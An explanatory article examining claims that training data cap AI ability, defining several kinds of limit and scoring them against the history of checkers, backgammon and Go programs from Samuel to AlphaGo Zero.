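# Predictions that training data would cap AI capability, and how they turned out

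## What the ceiling argument says and how to score it

Most current AI systems are built with machine learning. Programmers give a program many examples instead of writing rules for the task, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its outputs fit the examples. The examples often come from people, such as the moves of expert players, the text of books and websites, or the labels that hired workers attach to photographs. Since the first learning programs, people have argued that such data limits what a program can become. They say it will not outplay the players whose games it copied, or that it will stop improving once the examples run out. A *training-data ceiling* is any limit on a system's ability that is supposed to follow from the quality, coverage or quantity of its training data.

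The strongest form of the argument starts from the fact that training by imitation rewards a program only for matching the human expert's choice. If the expert blundered, the program is rewarded for repeating the blunder and penalized for finding a better move. Nothing in the procedure pushes the program to outplay the expert, so a perfect copy looks like the best possible outcome.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this intuition into a small theorem. Suppose that k experts supply the data, and write fᵢ(y|x) for the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. If an expert picked at random answers each question, a program that fits the data perfectly gives answer y with probability

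f̄(y|x) = [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)] / k

which is just the average of the experts. Now attach a reward to every answer. The program's expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. Two players who find the best move in 60 and 40 percent of positions yield a copy that finds it in 50 percent. Taken strictly, the theorem is harsher than the intuition, because the perfect copy only draws level with the average expert.

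The argument relies heavily on two assumptions, that all the experts face the same mix of questions and that the program gives its answers in the same proportions as the experts did. A program that always plays its most probable move breaks the second assumption. It takes something like a majority vote among the experts, and the result can be better than any of them achieves alone. Zhang and colleagues spend most of the paper on this exception, using chess as the test.

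The intuition also assumes that the data record human choices, but some data record the world. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book about AI risk, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the position of Mars night after night without working out the law behind its path. A program trained to predict the next entry in Brahe's journal does better the more accurately it predicts Mars, so training favours whatever in the program captures planetary motion, whether or not Brahe understood it. The page presents this as a point of principle, and mentions studies in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. The principle seems right, and it makes the ceiling argument much weaker for data that consist of measurements, though not for data that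 consist of decisions, such as moves or ratings.

### Four limits under one name

People who say that training data cap ability usually mean one of four things:

- *Demonstrator limit*: a system that imitates people can be no better than the people it imitates. A program that learned from club players will play like a club player.
- *Judge limit*: a system trained on human ratings can be no better than the raters can recognise. If raters cannot tell a correct proof from a persuasive wrong one, their ratings will not teach a program to prefer the correct one.
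- *Coverage limit*: a system fails on cases unlike any in its training data. A driving program that has only met dry roads skids on the first snow.
- *Supply limit*: progress stops when usable training data run out. Language models have improved by learning from more text, and people have written only so much of it.

All four claims appear within a few pages of *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), an essay by two of the best-known researchers in learning by trial and error. They write that imitating humans "in isolation" probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence across many important tasks, and that relying on human judges usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. They also write that most of the data that could still improve a strong system has been used up or soon will be. Their fourth claim is that new theorems and technologies are beyond what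 existing human data can capture. Any of these claims could be wrong while the others hold, though readers tend to treat them as one thesis.

For example, a program that outplays its teachers by avoiding their individual mistakes refutes the demonstrator limit, but it may still play badly in an opening that none of them ever played. Cunningham (2023) concedes this weakness in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, an essay that derives five ways for an imitator to outperform the people it imitates. When a program that copies expert moves makes a small error, it can end up in a position that experts seldom reach. It has few examples to draw on there, so its next guess is worse, and the errors compound.

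The argument depends heavily on what counts as "unlike" the training data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers questions that join two facts no single expert knows together. Suppose one person has written that a composer was born in a certain town, and another has written which river runs through that town. A program that learned both statements might name the river at the composer's birthplace, though neither writer could. Anyone who asserts a coverage limit should say whether it applies to new combinations of material in the data or only to material missing from it, because the first claim is far easier to refute.

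### One board game, learned from records and then from results

A program can learn a board game from a file of 100,000 games between strong human players. Given a position, it proposes a move, and the training procedure adjusts its settings towards the move the human chose. This is *imitation learning*, a form of supervised learning, which means learning from examples that come with answers. The training data need not include who won each game.

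A program can also learn without the file, by playing games. The training procedure strengthens the choices that led to wins and weakens those that led to losses. This is *reinforcement learning*, which Silver (2016) describes in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* as trial and error "solely from rewards or punishments". In *self-play*, the program plays against itself. The resulting games are *synthetic data*, meaning data produced by a program, and only computing time limits their number. They also get harder as the program improves. The demonstrator limit doesn't apply to pure self-play, which has no demonstrator, and the supply limit barely applies. The coverage limit still does, because the program encounters only the positions its own play leads to.

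Before moving, the program can also *search*, which means following many possible continuations and comparing where they end. Search can be added to either kind of training, and its results can be used for further training. The company DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program it built to play the board game Go without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that search usually picked much stronger moves than the program's neural network proposed on its own. DeepMind trained the network to reproduce the moves that search had found, then searched again with the improved network, and repeated the cycle.

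The rules settle who won, so none of this needs a human opinion about whether a move was good. A game result is an example of an *automatic check*, a test that determines whether an output is right without human opinion. Other examples are a program's unit tests, which run the code and compare its output with the expected output, and a proof checker, which verifies every step of a formal proof. The judge limit does not apply where a sound check exists, but there is no such check for an essay or a piece of legal advice.

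*Elo ratings* measure a player's strength. The stronger side's expected score, counting a draw as half a point, depends only on its rating lead D and equals 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76 and a lead of 400 about 0.91. In DeepMind's own tournament, the AlphaGo Zero network rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. At that gap, the network alone has practically no chance of beating the version with search, so a prediction about what "the program" will never do is ambiguous unless it specifies whether search is allowed.

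Large language models pass through similar phases. *Pretraining* is the imitation phase, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text, and it produces a *base model*. Further training may then use human ratings, automatic checks or both. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a version of the Chinese company's model that went straight from base model to reinforcement learning. The model was rewarded for correct final answers to mathematics problems, for code that passed a set of test cases, and for laying out its answers in the required format. The company's motive was a ceiling argument. It wrote that models that replicate human reasoning are "inherently capped" by the examples people provide.

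### The scoring rule

A ceiling claim is worth scoring only if it could turn out wrong. To be checkable, it has to name a training method and a level of ability, and preferably a date. It can then get one of three verdicts. The prediction *held* if neither the named method nor any other passed the limit. It *failed* if the named method passed the limit. It was *overtaken* if the named method stayed within the limit but another method passed it.

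An invented case shows why a forecast's wording matters. In 2000 the champion of some board game has a rating of 2,800. Adams writes that imitation alone will stop at expert level, and that no program trained only on human games will pass the champion by 2015. Brown makes the same prediction about AI in general, without mentioning a method. By 2010 the imitators have levelled off at 2,700. In 2012 a self-play program reaches 3,200, while the imitators stay at 2,700. Adams's forecast is scored "overtaken" because he was right about imitation but another method passed the champion, while Brown's is scored "failed" because his claim covered AI of any kind. Until 2012, the results fit both forecasts equally well. Brown's forecast could never be scored "overtaken", because that verdict requires success by a method outside the forecast, and a claim about AI in general covers every method.

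In one robotics study, whether the demonstrations capped the robot's performance depended on the training method. Li et al., in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, used demonstrations by people whose working constraints kept them from performing at their best. A robot arm trained to copy the demonstrated actions was slow. When the same demonstrations were used to infer a measure of progress, and the robot could look for shorter routes, it finished the task in 11 seconds, ten times faster than the copy.

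Scoring the argument also requires deciding which methods count as imitation. Cunningham points out that self-play does not, because the program observes directly whether it has won. A program that starts from human games and then moves to self-play therefore no longer counts as imitation. Neither does one that adds search, which uses the rules of the game as well as the records of human play. Always choosing the most probable human move still counts, because it adds no information beyond those records. If a program beats the players it learned from by doing only that, the demonstrator limit has failed outright.

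An undated prediction can fail at any time, but the best score it can get in the meantime is "held so far". Silver and Sutton's sentence about imitation is undated. It names a method, but its level of capability is loose ("many important topics and tasks") and the claim is qualified with "likely".

### What "human level" can mean

A level is definite only if we specify which humans set it. Cunningham distinguishes four grades of "superhuman", each with its own formula for the error that a program has to match or beat. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cem each estimate two quantities whose true values are both 10. Ann answers 10 and 16, Bob 4 and 10, and Cem 13 and 7. Ann and Bob each have a mean squared error of 18, and Cem has 9.

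| Grade | The program's error must be no larger than | Squared error to match |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average of the individual errors | 15 |
| Medium | the error of the group's average answer | 1 |
| Strong | the error of the best single person | 9 |
| Super-strong | the error of whoever is best on each question | 0 |

A program with a squared error of 5 is superhuman by the weak and strong grades but not by the other two. The group's average is so accurate here because the individual errors mostly cancel. If Ann had answered 10 to both questions while Bob and Cem answered 16 to both, the average answer would have been 14, and the best person would have answered both correctly. Cunningham therefore doesn't rank medium against strong.

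The choice of people matters as much as the formula. The weak grade means "better than the average person" if the group is the general public and "better than the average expert" if it consists of experts. With a group of experts, the strong grade is set by the best expert, and the super-strong grade by the best expert on each question, a standard that no single person may be able to meet.

Cunningham thinks imitation can easily reach every grade except the super-strong one. An experiment by Abreu and colleagues fits that view. They invented a web of facts about fictional people and places, simulated 100 experts who each knew a random 20 percent of it and were wrong about the rest, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. The model answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly, four times the score of any of the experts, so it clearly passed the strong grade.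 But because there were 100 experts with independent errors, almost every fact was known to at least one of them. The super-strong bar was therefore almost 100 percent, and the model fell short of it. The errors were independent only because the experiment was designed that way. Real people share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues say, and a majority vote doesn't remove those.

Published human baselines are often vaguer than any of this. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten English language-understanding tasks on which several systems had overtaken the human baseline. For six of the tasks, the human score came from 100 sampled items, with five crowdworkers voting on each, which is roughly the medium grade. For a seventh, it was the average of individual annotators' scores, which is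 the weak grade. Another task relied on crowdworkers who earned an average of $3.60 an hour. In chess, by contrast, the computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, then the world champion.

### When the answer key is human opinion

Many tests are also flawed because people wrote the answer key. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, observe that treating human labels as the truth assumes that the human is better than the model. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 items out of 100. A program that gets everything right scores 90, while one that reproduces the key, mistakes included, scores 100. Such a test cannot measure performance better than its own key, and near the top it ranks systems in the wrong order. Systems do beat the human baseline on these tests, but mostly because individual people disagree with the majority label more often than a consistent program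 does.

Go programs provide a real example of this inversion. Silver and colleagues trained a second network to predict expert moves and compared it with the self-play one. The imitator predicted human professionals' moves better but lost to the self-play program, which matched those moves at most half the time, according to the reading in *A ceiling for human expertise*. Scoring the two programs by how often they matched professionals would have ranked the weaker player first, and only the game result showed that this ranking was wrong.

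Xu and colleagues offer a partial solution. If two annotators are each right 90 percent of the time, and one being right does not make the other less likely to be right, they must agree on at least 81 percent of items. So if average agreement across a large pool of annotators is 81 percent, their average accuracy is at most about 90 percent. A model that matches the majority label on 93 percent of items is then better than the average annotator, provided that where the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake. By this method, several existing models for judging the sentiment of a text or whether one sentence implies another were probably better than the average annotator. But the assumption is a strong one for a model that learned from the same sort of people, and even when it is true, the method establishes only the weak grade.

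For some tasks, human opinion is the only standard of correctness. A sentence means roughly what its readers take it to mean, so a program can be more consistent than a single reader but hardly more correct than all of them. The label on a photograph can be checked against a fact, such as whether there was a dog in front of the camera. To test whether a program can recognize images better than people, Cunningham suggests either taking new photographs of dogs, so that the tester knows the answer without asking anyone, or blurring old ones that people have already identified.

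## Checkers and backgammon: the first tests

The claim that a machine can give back only what people put into it is older than machine learning. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She meant that people would have to supply the method, not that they would know the results in advance. In the same notes, she suggested using the engine for astronomical calculations that people kept getting wrong, such as the disturbances in the moon's orbit.

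The mathematician Alan Turing answered Lovelace in 1950. He argued that knowing a machine's rules does not mean knowing everything that follows from them, and said that machines often surprised him. He also proposed starting with a simple program and teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. He expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside the program. He also pointed out that Lovelace had not written that the engine could do *only* what we know how to order.

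In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who had written *Cybernetics*, attacked the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in. By then, real programs had learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, he wrote, they could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them. He granted that they weighed a fixed list of factors, but people who had played them still found them original.

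That programmer was Arthur Samuel of IBM, who rejected Wiener's conclusion in a reply published in *Science* four months later. In the passages that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces, he defends the belief Wiener had attacked, that barring malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He wrote that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Yet his own 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, had reported that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time.

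The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Samuel was talking about aims, while Wiener was talking mostly about skill and about how hard it is to supervise a machine that acts faster than its makers can follow. Samuel had given the program a term that rewarded having more pieces than the opponent. He noted that if he reversed the term's sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at losing its pieces. So the program got its aim from Samuel and much of its skill from play. Samuel never accepted Wiener's view, and in draft comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) still complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation".

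Neither Lovelace nor Samuel named a level of ability or a date, so their statements cannot be judged right or wrong. Researchers can still test how well a program plays, given what people supplied.

### How the checkers program learned

Samuel's program looked at least three moves ahead, and up to 20 when captures were pending. It scored each position it reached with a weighted sum of terms such as piece advantage and freedom to move. It then chose the move that led to the best score, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the program.

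Samuel tried two ways of learning. One was plain memory, in which the program stored positions it had met and the scores it had calculated for them by looking ahead. When a three-move search ended at a stored position, the program could use a score already based on three further moves, so it was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 positions stored, it played the opening very well and recognized most won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. He rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions to do much better. This is a simple example of the coverage limit, because stored positions help only when they come up again.

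The other method adjusted the weights. Samuel had the program play as two opponents, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during the game, while Beta kept its own fixed. After each of its moves, Alpha compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score it now got by looking ahead from the current one. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, and Alpha shifted weight towards the terms that had raised the earlier score. When Alpha won, Beta took over its weights. When Alpha had lost three times, its learning had probably gone wrong, so the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to change its course. Fairly good amateurs who played the program partway through its first 28 training games called it "tricky but beatable".

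The program still relied heavily on people. Samuel wrote the list of 38 terms from which it picked 16 at a time, and he found no satisfactory way for it to invent its own. He also tried and failed to define some of the ideas that expert players used. He concluded that learning programs could now greatly outperform an average person, but that he had run too few tests to prove that the learning was stable or that the final weights were the best available.

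Samuel mostly kept master games out of the training and used them to test the program, counting how many legal moves it ranked below the master's move and how many above it. The best set of weights he tried for the memory version put the master's move ahead of roughly four-fifths of the alternatives. In a second study, published in 1967, he used master games for imitation learning, in which the program adjusted its scoring so that the moves masters had chosen ranked higher.

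The program soon became known as a stronger player than it was. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Nealey did not win that title until 1966. Later analysis with Chinook, a far stronger program, showed that Nealey had made a losing mistake, Samuel's program had then made one that allowed a draw, and Nealey had missed it. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight.

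So the program did outplay its author, but that was an easy standard to meet, and it is little evidence about the demonstrator limit because Samuel had not been the demonstrator. A proper test needs two copies of one program, one trained on expert moves and the other on its own games, and backgammon provided such a test.

### One network, trained two ways

In backgammon, two players roll dice to race their pieces around a board in opposite directions. A player can send a lone opposing piece back to the start or block its path. Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, chose the game partly because good play depends more on judging positions than on looking far ahead. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992), he trained neural networks on a description of the board that gave only the number of pieces at each location and whose turn it was.

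The imitation networks learned from more than 15,000 positions for which a human expert had picked the best move. Training pushed the score of that move above those of the other legal moves. The self-play networks had the same inputs and structure, but they started from random weights and trained without human games.

A self-play network finds out only at the end of a game whether it has won, and a normal game lasts 50 to 60 moves. Something has to divide the credit among them. Tesauro used a method that Richard Sutton, co-author of the essay on experience, had published in 1988. It is called *temporal-difference learning*, because the network learns from the difference between one prediction and the next. It works like this:

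1. The network estimates P, White's chance of winning from the current position.
2. It also scores the position after each legal move. White plays the move with the highest score, Black the one with the lowest.
3. The training program compares the estimate for the new position with the estimate for the old one.
4. It changes the network's weights so that the old estimate moves towards the new one, and it corrects still earlier estimates in the same direction by smaller amounts.
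5. After the last move, the actual result (1 if White won, 0 if Black did) takes the place of the next estimate.

As a formula, the change in the weights w after step t is

Δw = α (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) × [∇Pₜ + λ∇Pₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Pₜ₋₂ + …]

where ∇P says how each weight would have to change to raise that estimate, α sets the size of the correction (0.1 here), and λ sets how quickly it fades for earlier positions (0.7 here). Suppose the network gives White chances of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.30 in three successive positions, and then White wins. The rise from 0.50 to 0.60 pushes the first estimate up. The drop to 0.30 pushes the second estimate down, and the first down with 0.7 of the strength. The win is 0.70 better than the last estimate, so it pushes the third estimate up at full strength, the second at 0.7 and the first at 0.49. Over many games, information about who won spreads backwards from the final positions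 to the opening.

Samuel's program used an early version of this idea when it compared earlier and later scores. But it needed the piece advantage as a fixed intermediate goal, while Tesauro's needed only the rules and the result of each game.

Turing had observed that when a pupil is taught only by rewards and punishments, the amount of information it receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Tesauro similarly calculated that a game yields about one bit of information, and that each of the network's several thousand weights probably had to be accurate to at least four to eight bits, so training should take tens of thousands of games. The largest network trained on 200,000 games, which took two weeks on a workstation.

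Tesauro tested the networks against Gammontool, a program typical of commercial software at the time, in runs of 10,000 games. The best imitator won 59.4 percent of its games and the best self-play network won 66.2 percent. In 10,000 games against each other, the self-play network won 55 to 45. The imitators had not trained on the closing race, when the two sides have passed each other and can no longer interfere, so in the Gammontool tests Tesauro let Gammontool play that phase for both sides. This also helped the self-play network, which had learned the race rather poorly.

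He estimated that beginners would win about 40 percent of games against Gammontool, decent intermediate players 60 percent and experts 75 percent. The imitating network had therefore reached intermediate level, well short of the experts it copied. The self-play network had beaten it but had not yet reached expert level either.

On 500 test positions, the imitators agreed with the expert's choice more often than the self-play networks did, but still lost the games. The same thing happened 25 years later with the two Go networks described earlier.

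### Why the imitator lost

Tesauro explained the result by the networks' different styles of play. The imitators had picked up the expert's patient blocking game, which often leads to tangled positions, with blockades on both sides, that the expert could play but the networks could not evaluate properly. The self-play networks preferred running and direct attack. He suggested that an imitator may steer into situations it doesn't know how to handle, whereas a program that learns from its own games at least gets practice in the situations its play brings about.

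Tesauro's experiments on simpler parts of the game fit this account. In the final phase, when both sides are only removing pieces, exact tables give the best move, and by that standard the self-play networks only caught up with the networks trained by imitation. On racing positions in general they remained slightly behind, though Tesauro had written the answer key for those positions himself. They did better only when the networks played whole games and had to handle positions that their own earlier moves had led to.

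The evidence isn't conclusive, because the comparison held the inputs and the network constant but not the amount of data. The 200,000 games, at 50 or more moves each, produced at least 10 million positions, while the imitators had 15,000, so some of the gap may come from the extra data.

An imitator's errors compound, as Cunningham concedes, and Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell later calculated how quickly they can grow. Suppose a task has T steps, and the imitator errs with probability e on the positions that the expert would reach. After a first error, its training no longer guarantees any accuracy, and in the worst case every later step is wrong too. There are T chances to make that first error and each can spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of extra wrong steps can be as high as order e × T². For a learner trained on the situations that its own play produces, the number is of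 order e × T, provided that it can recover from a single mistake with few further errors.

With an error rate of 1 percent and 50 steps, about the length of a backgammon game, the imitator's bound is 0.01 × 2,500 = 25 wrong steps, and the other learner's is 0.5. The imitator's bound is loose, because an imitator that has a 1 percent chance of erring at each step and never makes a good move after its first error averages about 11 wrong steps out of 50. At error rates above 2 percent, the e × T² bound exceeds the total number of steps, so it is uninformative.

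The bound compares the learner with its demonstrator, so it can explain why an imitator ends up below the expert but not why any program would end up above. If an expert marked the right move in each position the learner reached through its own play, that would correct the drift, but the expert's judgement would still be the standard. Self-play replaces both the training positions and the teacher at once, so Tesauro's experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

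### From Neurogammon to TD-Gammon

Before these experiments, Tesauro had built Neurogammon, which learned from expert games and also received hand-made *features*, numbers computed from the board to capture ideas that experts use. It convincingly won the backgammon tournament at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. The self-play network without any features won half of 10,000 games against it. Tesauro noted that this went against a "widely held belief" among researchers, none of whom he named, that strong game programs needed hand-made features.

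He then gave Neurogammon's features to a self-play network. The short conference version of Tesauro's *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* reports the result, which completes a two-by-two comparison of the percentage of games won against Gammontool:

| Learned from | Board position only | With hand-made features |
|---|---|---|
| Expert moves | 59.4 | 65 (Neurogammon) |
| Self-play | 66.2 | 73 |

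The right-hand column is less controlled because the 73 percent came from a larger network trained for more than 300,000 games. Still, the features seem to have added about six points for either kind of learner. At this scale, human knowledge helped the self-play program rather than holding it back.

The network with features became TD-Gammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports results for three versions, in points because a backgammon win can count for more than one. Version 1.0 lost a net 13 points over 51 games against Bill Robertie and Paul Magriel, both former world champions, and Malcolm Davis, then ranked 11th in the world. Version 2.0, which had trained for longer and searched two steps ahead, lost a net 7 points over 38 games against leading players. Version 2.1 lost to Robertie by one point over 40 games, and Robertie trailed until the last game.

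Forty games with dice are far too few to show which of two nearly equal players is stronger. Robertie thought version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans, and that its steadiness would make it the favourite in a long session. Kit Woolsey, another of the world's top players, analysed dozens of its games and judged its positional play "far better than mine", though he found its technique in simple endings imperfect.

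Opening play gives better evidence that self-play had taken TD-Gammon beyond human experts. For 30 years nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which meant moving a single piece to a valuable point where the opponent had a good chance of hitting it, so a program that copied the experts of the 1980s would have learned to slot. TD-Gammon rated splitting its two rearmost pieces higher. When it played the game out from each position thousands of times with different dice, splitting did better. That test relies partly on the program's own evaluation of positions, but a few top players tried the split after Robertie published the analysis in 1992, with some notable tournament successes. By 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

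In backgammon, the demonstrator limit held for imitation, but self-play got past it. Tesauro's imitation-trained programs, with or without features, stayed well below expert level, while TD-Gammon reached the level of the world's best players through self-play. Self-play was not the only cause, because TD-Gammon also used hand-made features and, from version 2.0, a little search. This conclusion applies to the general claim, since Tesauro cites no dated forecast that the results could settle.

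Tesauro suspected that the dice had helped his program learn. They force a program into positions it would not have chosen, so even a poor player sees a wide range of the game. They also help bring every game to an end, however badly the two sides play. Without dice, a program could settle into a narrow set of lines and a terrible strategy that happens to work when it plays itself. Researchers had already seen this happen in checkers and Go. Tesauro thought self-play in games without dice would need another source of randomness. He also expected chess and Go to be harder to learn from a bare description of the board, because the value of a piece in those games depends more on the pieces around it.

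## Go: from human game records to self-play

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by completely enclosing it. The game has no dice, and a typical position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. Tesauro had doubted that self-play would work well in a game like this, and for two decades, programs that learned Go by playing themselves reached only a weak amateur level. The best programs of the early 2010s reached a strong amateur level by combining search with move patterns that programmers wrote by hand or extracted from human games.

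In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. Fan was a 2-dan professional, the second-lowest of nine professional ranks. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016 and challenged Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 international titles, to a five-game match in March.

### What people expected of the match

Lee expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. He thought the program had played a few levels below him in the October games and had not had enough time to improve, CTV News reported in February 2016. He added that in a year or two the result would be hard to guess. He became less confident as he learned more about the program. *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m* (Yoon, 2016) reports that on the eve of the match he conceded that an algorithm able to mimic human intuition might take a game from him if he made a mistake.

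Most of the other doubters also argued from the October games. Tilley (2016), in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, a thread on a Go forum, noted that the champion Cho Chikun took six years to go from strong amateur to professional and about twelve more to start winning the big titles. He thought AlphaGo had done the easy part, and he forecast a 4–1 win for Lee. Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote the checkers program Chinook, compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy without much experience. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, he picked Lee to win but thought a program might reach the top within a year or two. Kierulf (2016), in *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, expected Lee to lose a game or two but win the match. He also complained that AlphaGo copied professionals' standard patterns in positions where they didn't fit. That is closer to an argument about training, but he based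 his forecast on the mistakes in the October games.

These are estimates of how strong a program was and how fast it could improve. They are not claims that training data cap ability.

Two people did argue that learning from human games would limit AlphaGo. Toby Manning, who had refereed the October match, argued in *Google vs. Go*, an article in The Verge, that a pupil who only listens to a teacher will struggle to become the stronger player. He expected Lee to win 4–1 or 3–2. A forum member replying to Tilley argued that because AlphaGo learned from human games, its ceiling would be "similar to that of humans" until it had enough experience to see the flaws in those games. Another member asked whether this hadn't already happened, since the program had beaten a professional after learning from strong amateurs. The first member replied that DeepMind was now said to be using professional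 games, whose flaws would take longer to find.

Neither doubter based his argument on the amateur standard of the games. Manning thought AlphaGo had studied professionals, but the published data came from players ranked 6 to 9 dan on KGS, an internet Go server, most of them probably amateurs. A third forum member had noticed this in January, in the same thread where pookpooi (2016) extrapolated AlphaGo's progress to a win over Lee, but he concluded that better games would make the program even stronger.

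AlphaGo won 4–1. The doubters had probably judged the October version correctly, since CNRS News reported before the match that DeepMind's own engineers did not think it would have beaten Lee. But the doubters underestimated how much AlphaGo would improve over the next five months. In a later DeepMind tournament, the version that beat Fan had an Elo rating of 3,144 and the version that beat Lee had 3,739, a gap that predicts a score of about 97 percent for the stronger player.

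Lee's forecast was therefore wrong about the speed of progress, and it tells us little about limits on capability. Manning's forecast is more interesting, but judging it requires knowing how much of AlphaGo's strength came from learning from human games.

### What each part of AlphaGo contributed

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, January 2016) describes the October version in enough detail to examine its components separately.

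AlphaGo's training began with imitation learning on 28 million positions from games on the KGS Go server. The most accurate network predicted the human player's move in 57.0 percent of unseen positions, up from a previous best of 44.4 percent. AlphaGo used a smaller, faster version that scored 55.4 percent. Small differences in accuracy had a large effect on playing strength. When neither used search, a network that scored 55.9 percent won 67 percent of its games against the 55.4 percent one.

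DeepMind then copied the network and trained the copy through self-play, using reinforcement learning on 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. This took one day. The copy won more than 80 percent of its games against the original, a lead of about 240 Elo points. DeepMind estimated that, without search, the copy played at about 3 dan amateur level, still below the people whose games had been used to train the original.

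The third part was a *value network*, which estimates who will win from a given position. The 160,000 KGS games contained 29.4 million positions but only 160,000 results, and consecutive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result. A network trained on them memorised the games, with an error of 0.19 on positions it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind overcame this small data shortage with synthetic data, replacing the human games with one position from each of 30 million self-play games. The errors became 0.226 and 0.234, so the network did about as well on new positions as on ones it had seen.

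Finally, AlphaGo searched. It built up a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations from the current position. At each point in a simulation it followed the move with the highest value of

average result so far + bonus, where the bonus is proportional to P / (1 + N)

P is the probability that the human-trained network gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore looked first at moves a person might play, and then increasingly at moves that had turned out well. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged two estimates of the outcome, one from the value network and one from a *playout*, in which a crude but very fast move-picker, also trained on human games, finished the game. After the last simulation, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

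DeepMind then ran a tournament between versions with parts missing:

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Human-trained network, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with playouts and value network, without the human-trained network | 2,077 |
| Search with human-trained network and value network, no playouts | 2,177 |
| Search with human-trained network and playouts, no value network | 2,416 |
| Full program, one machine | 2,890 |
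| Full program, many machines | 3,140 |

Fan Hui was rated 2,908 on this scale. Among the older programs, Pachi (2 dan on KGS) was rated 1,298, and two commercial programs (6 dan) were rated about 1,900.

Training on human records alone gave AlphaGo an Elo rating of 1,517, which is between a 2-dan and a 6-dan amateur and below the players it imitated. Adding search, but nothing learned from self-play, raised the rating to 2,416. That was well above every earlier program, but Fan Hui would still have been expected to score about 94 percent against it. The value network, which learned from self-play, added the last 474 points and made the single-machine program roughly Fan's equal.

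Each component's contribution depends on the order in which one adds them. Removing the human-trained network from the full program lowered its rating by 813 points, more than removing the value network did. Human games were very useful to AlphaGo as a guide to which moves to consider. The copy strengthened by self-play was a worse guide, although it was the better player. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a wide range of promising moves, while the self-play copy had concentrated on a single best one.

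This kind of guide does not confine the search to human moves. Move 37 in the second game against Lee astonished professional commentators. Fan recounts on Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it. A program that only imitated humans would almost never have played it, but in AlphaGo's search a low probability only delays when a move is first tried.

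The version that played Lee relied even more on self-play. DeepMind trained its value network on games that the whole program, search included, had played against itself, and repeated the process several times. It also used larger networks and trained them for longer. Before the match, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told the Korean paper ETNews that the company had built up high-quality data from "self-study".

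Manning wrongly predicted that AlphaGo would lose to Lee, but his reasoning about the demonstrator limit held for imitation. The part of AlphaGo trained only to imitate human players remained weaker than they were. The full program surpassed them because it added search and self-play.

### The same network, trained on people and on itself

Every version in the tournament used human games somewhere, if only in the playouts, so the results left open whether AlphaGo needed them to get started or would have been better off without them. In its 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind leaned towards the second view, warning that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on the systems that learn from it. DeepMind trained two networks of identical design, one on the KGS games and the other only on games it played against itself, in an experiment similar to Tesauro's in backgammon.

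The network trained on human games predicted 54.3 percent of the moves in a collection of professional games, while the self-play network predicted 49.0 percent after three days of training. But when both used search, the self-play network became the stronger player within its first 24 hours of training. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version 100–0.

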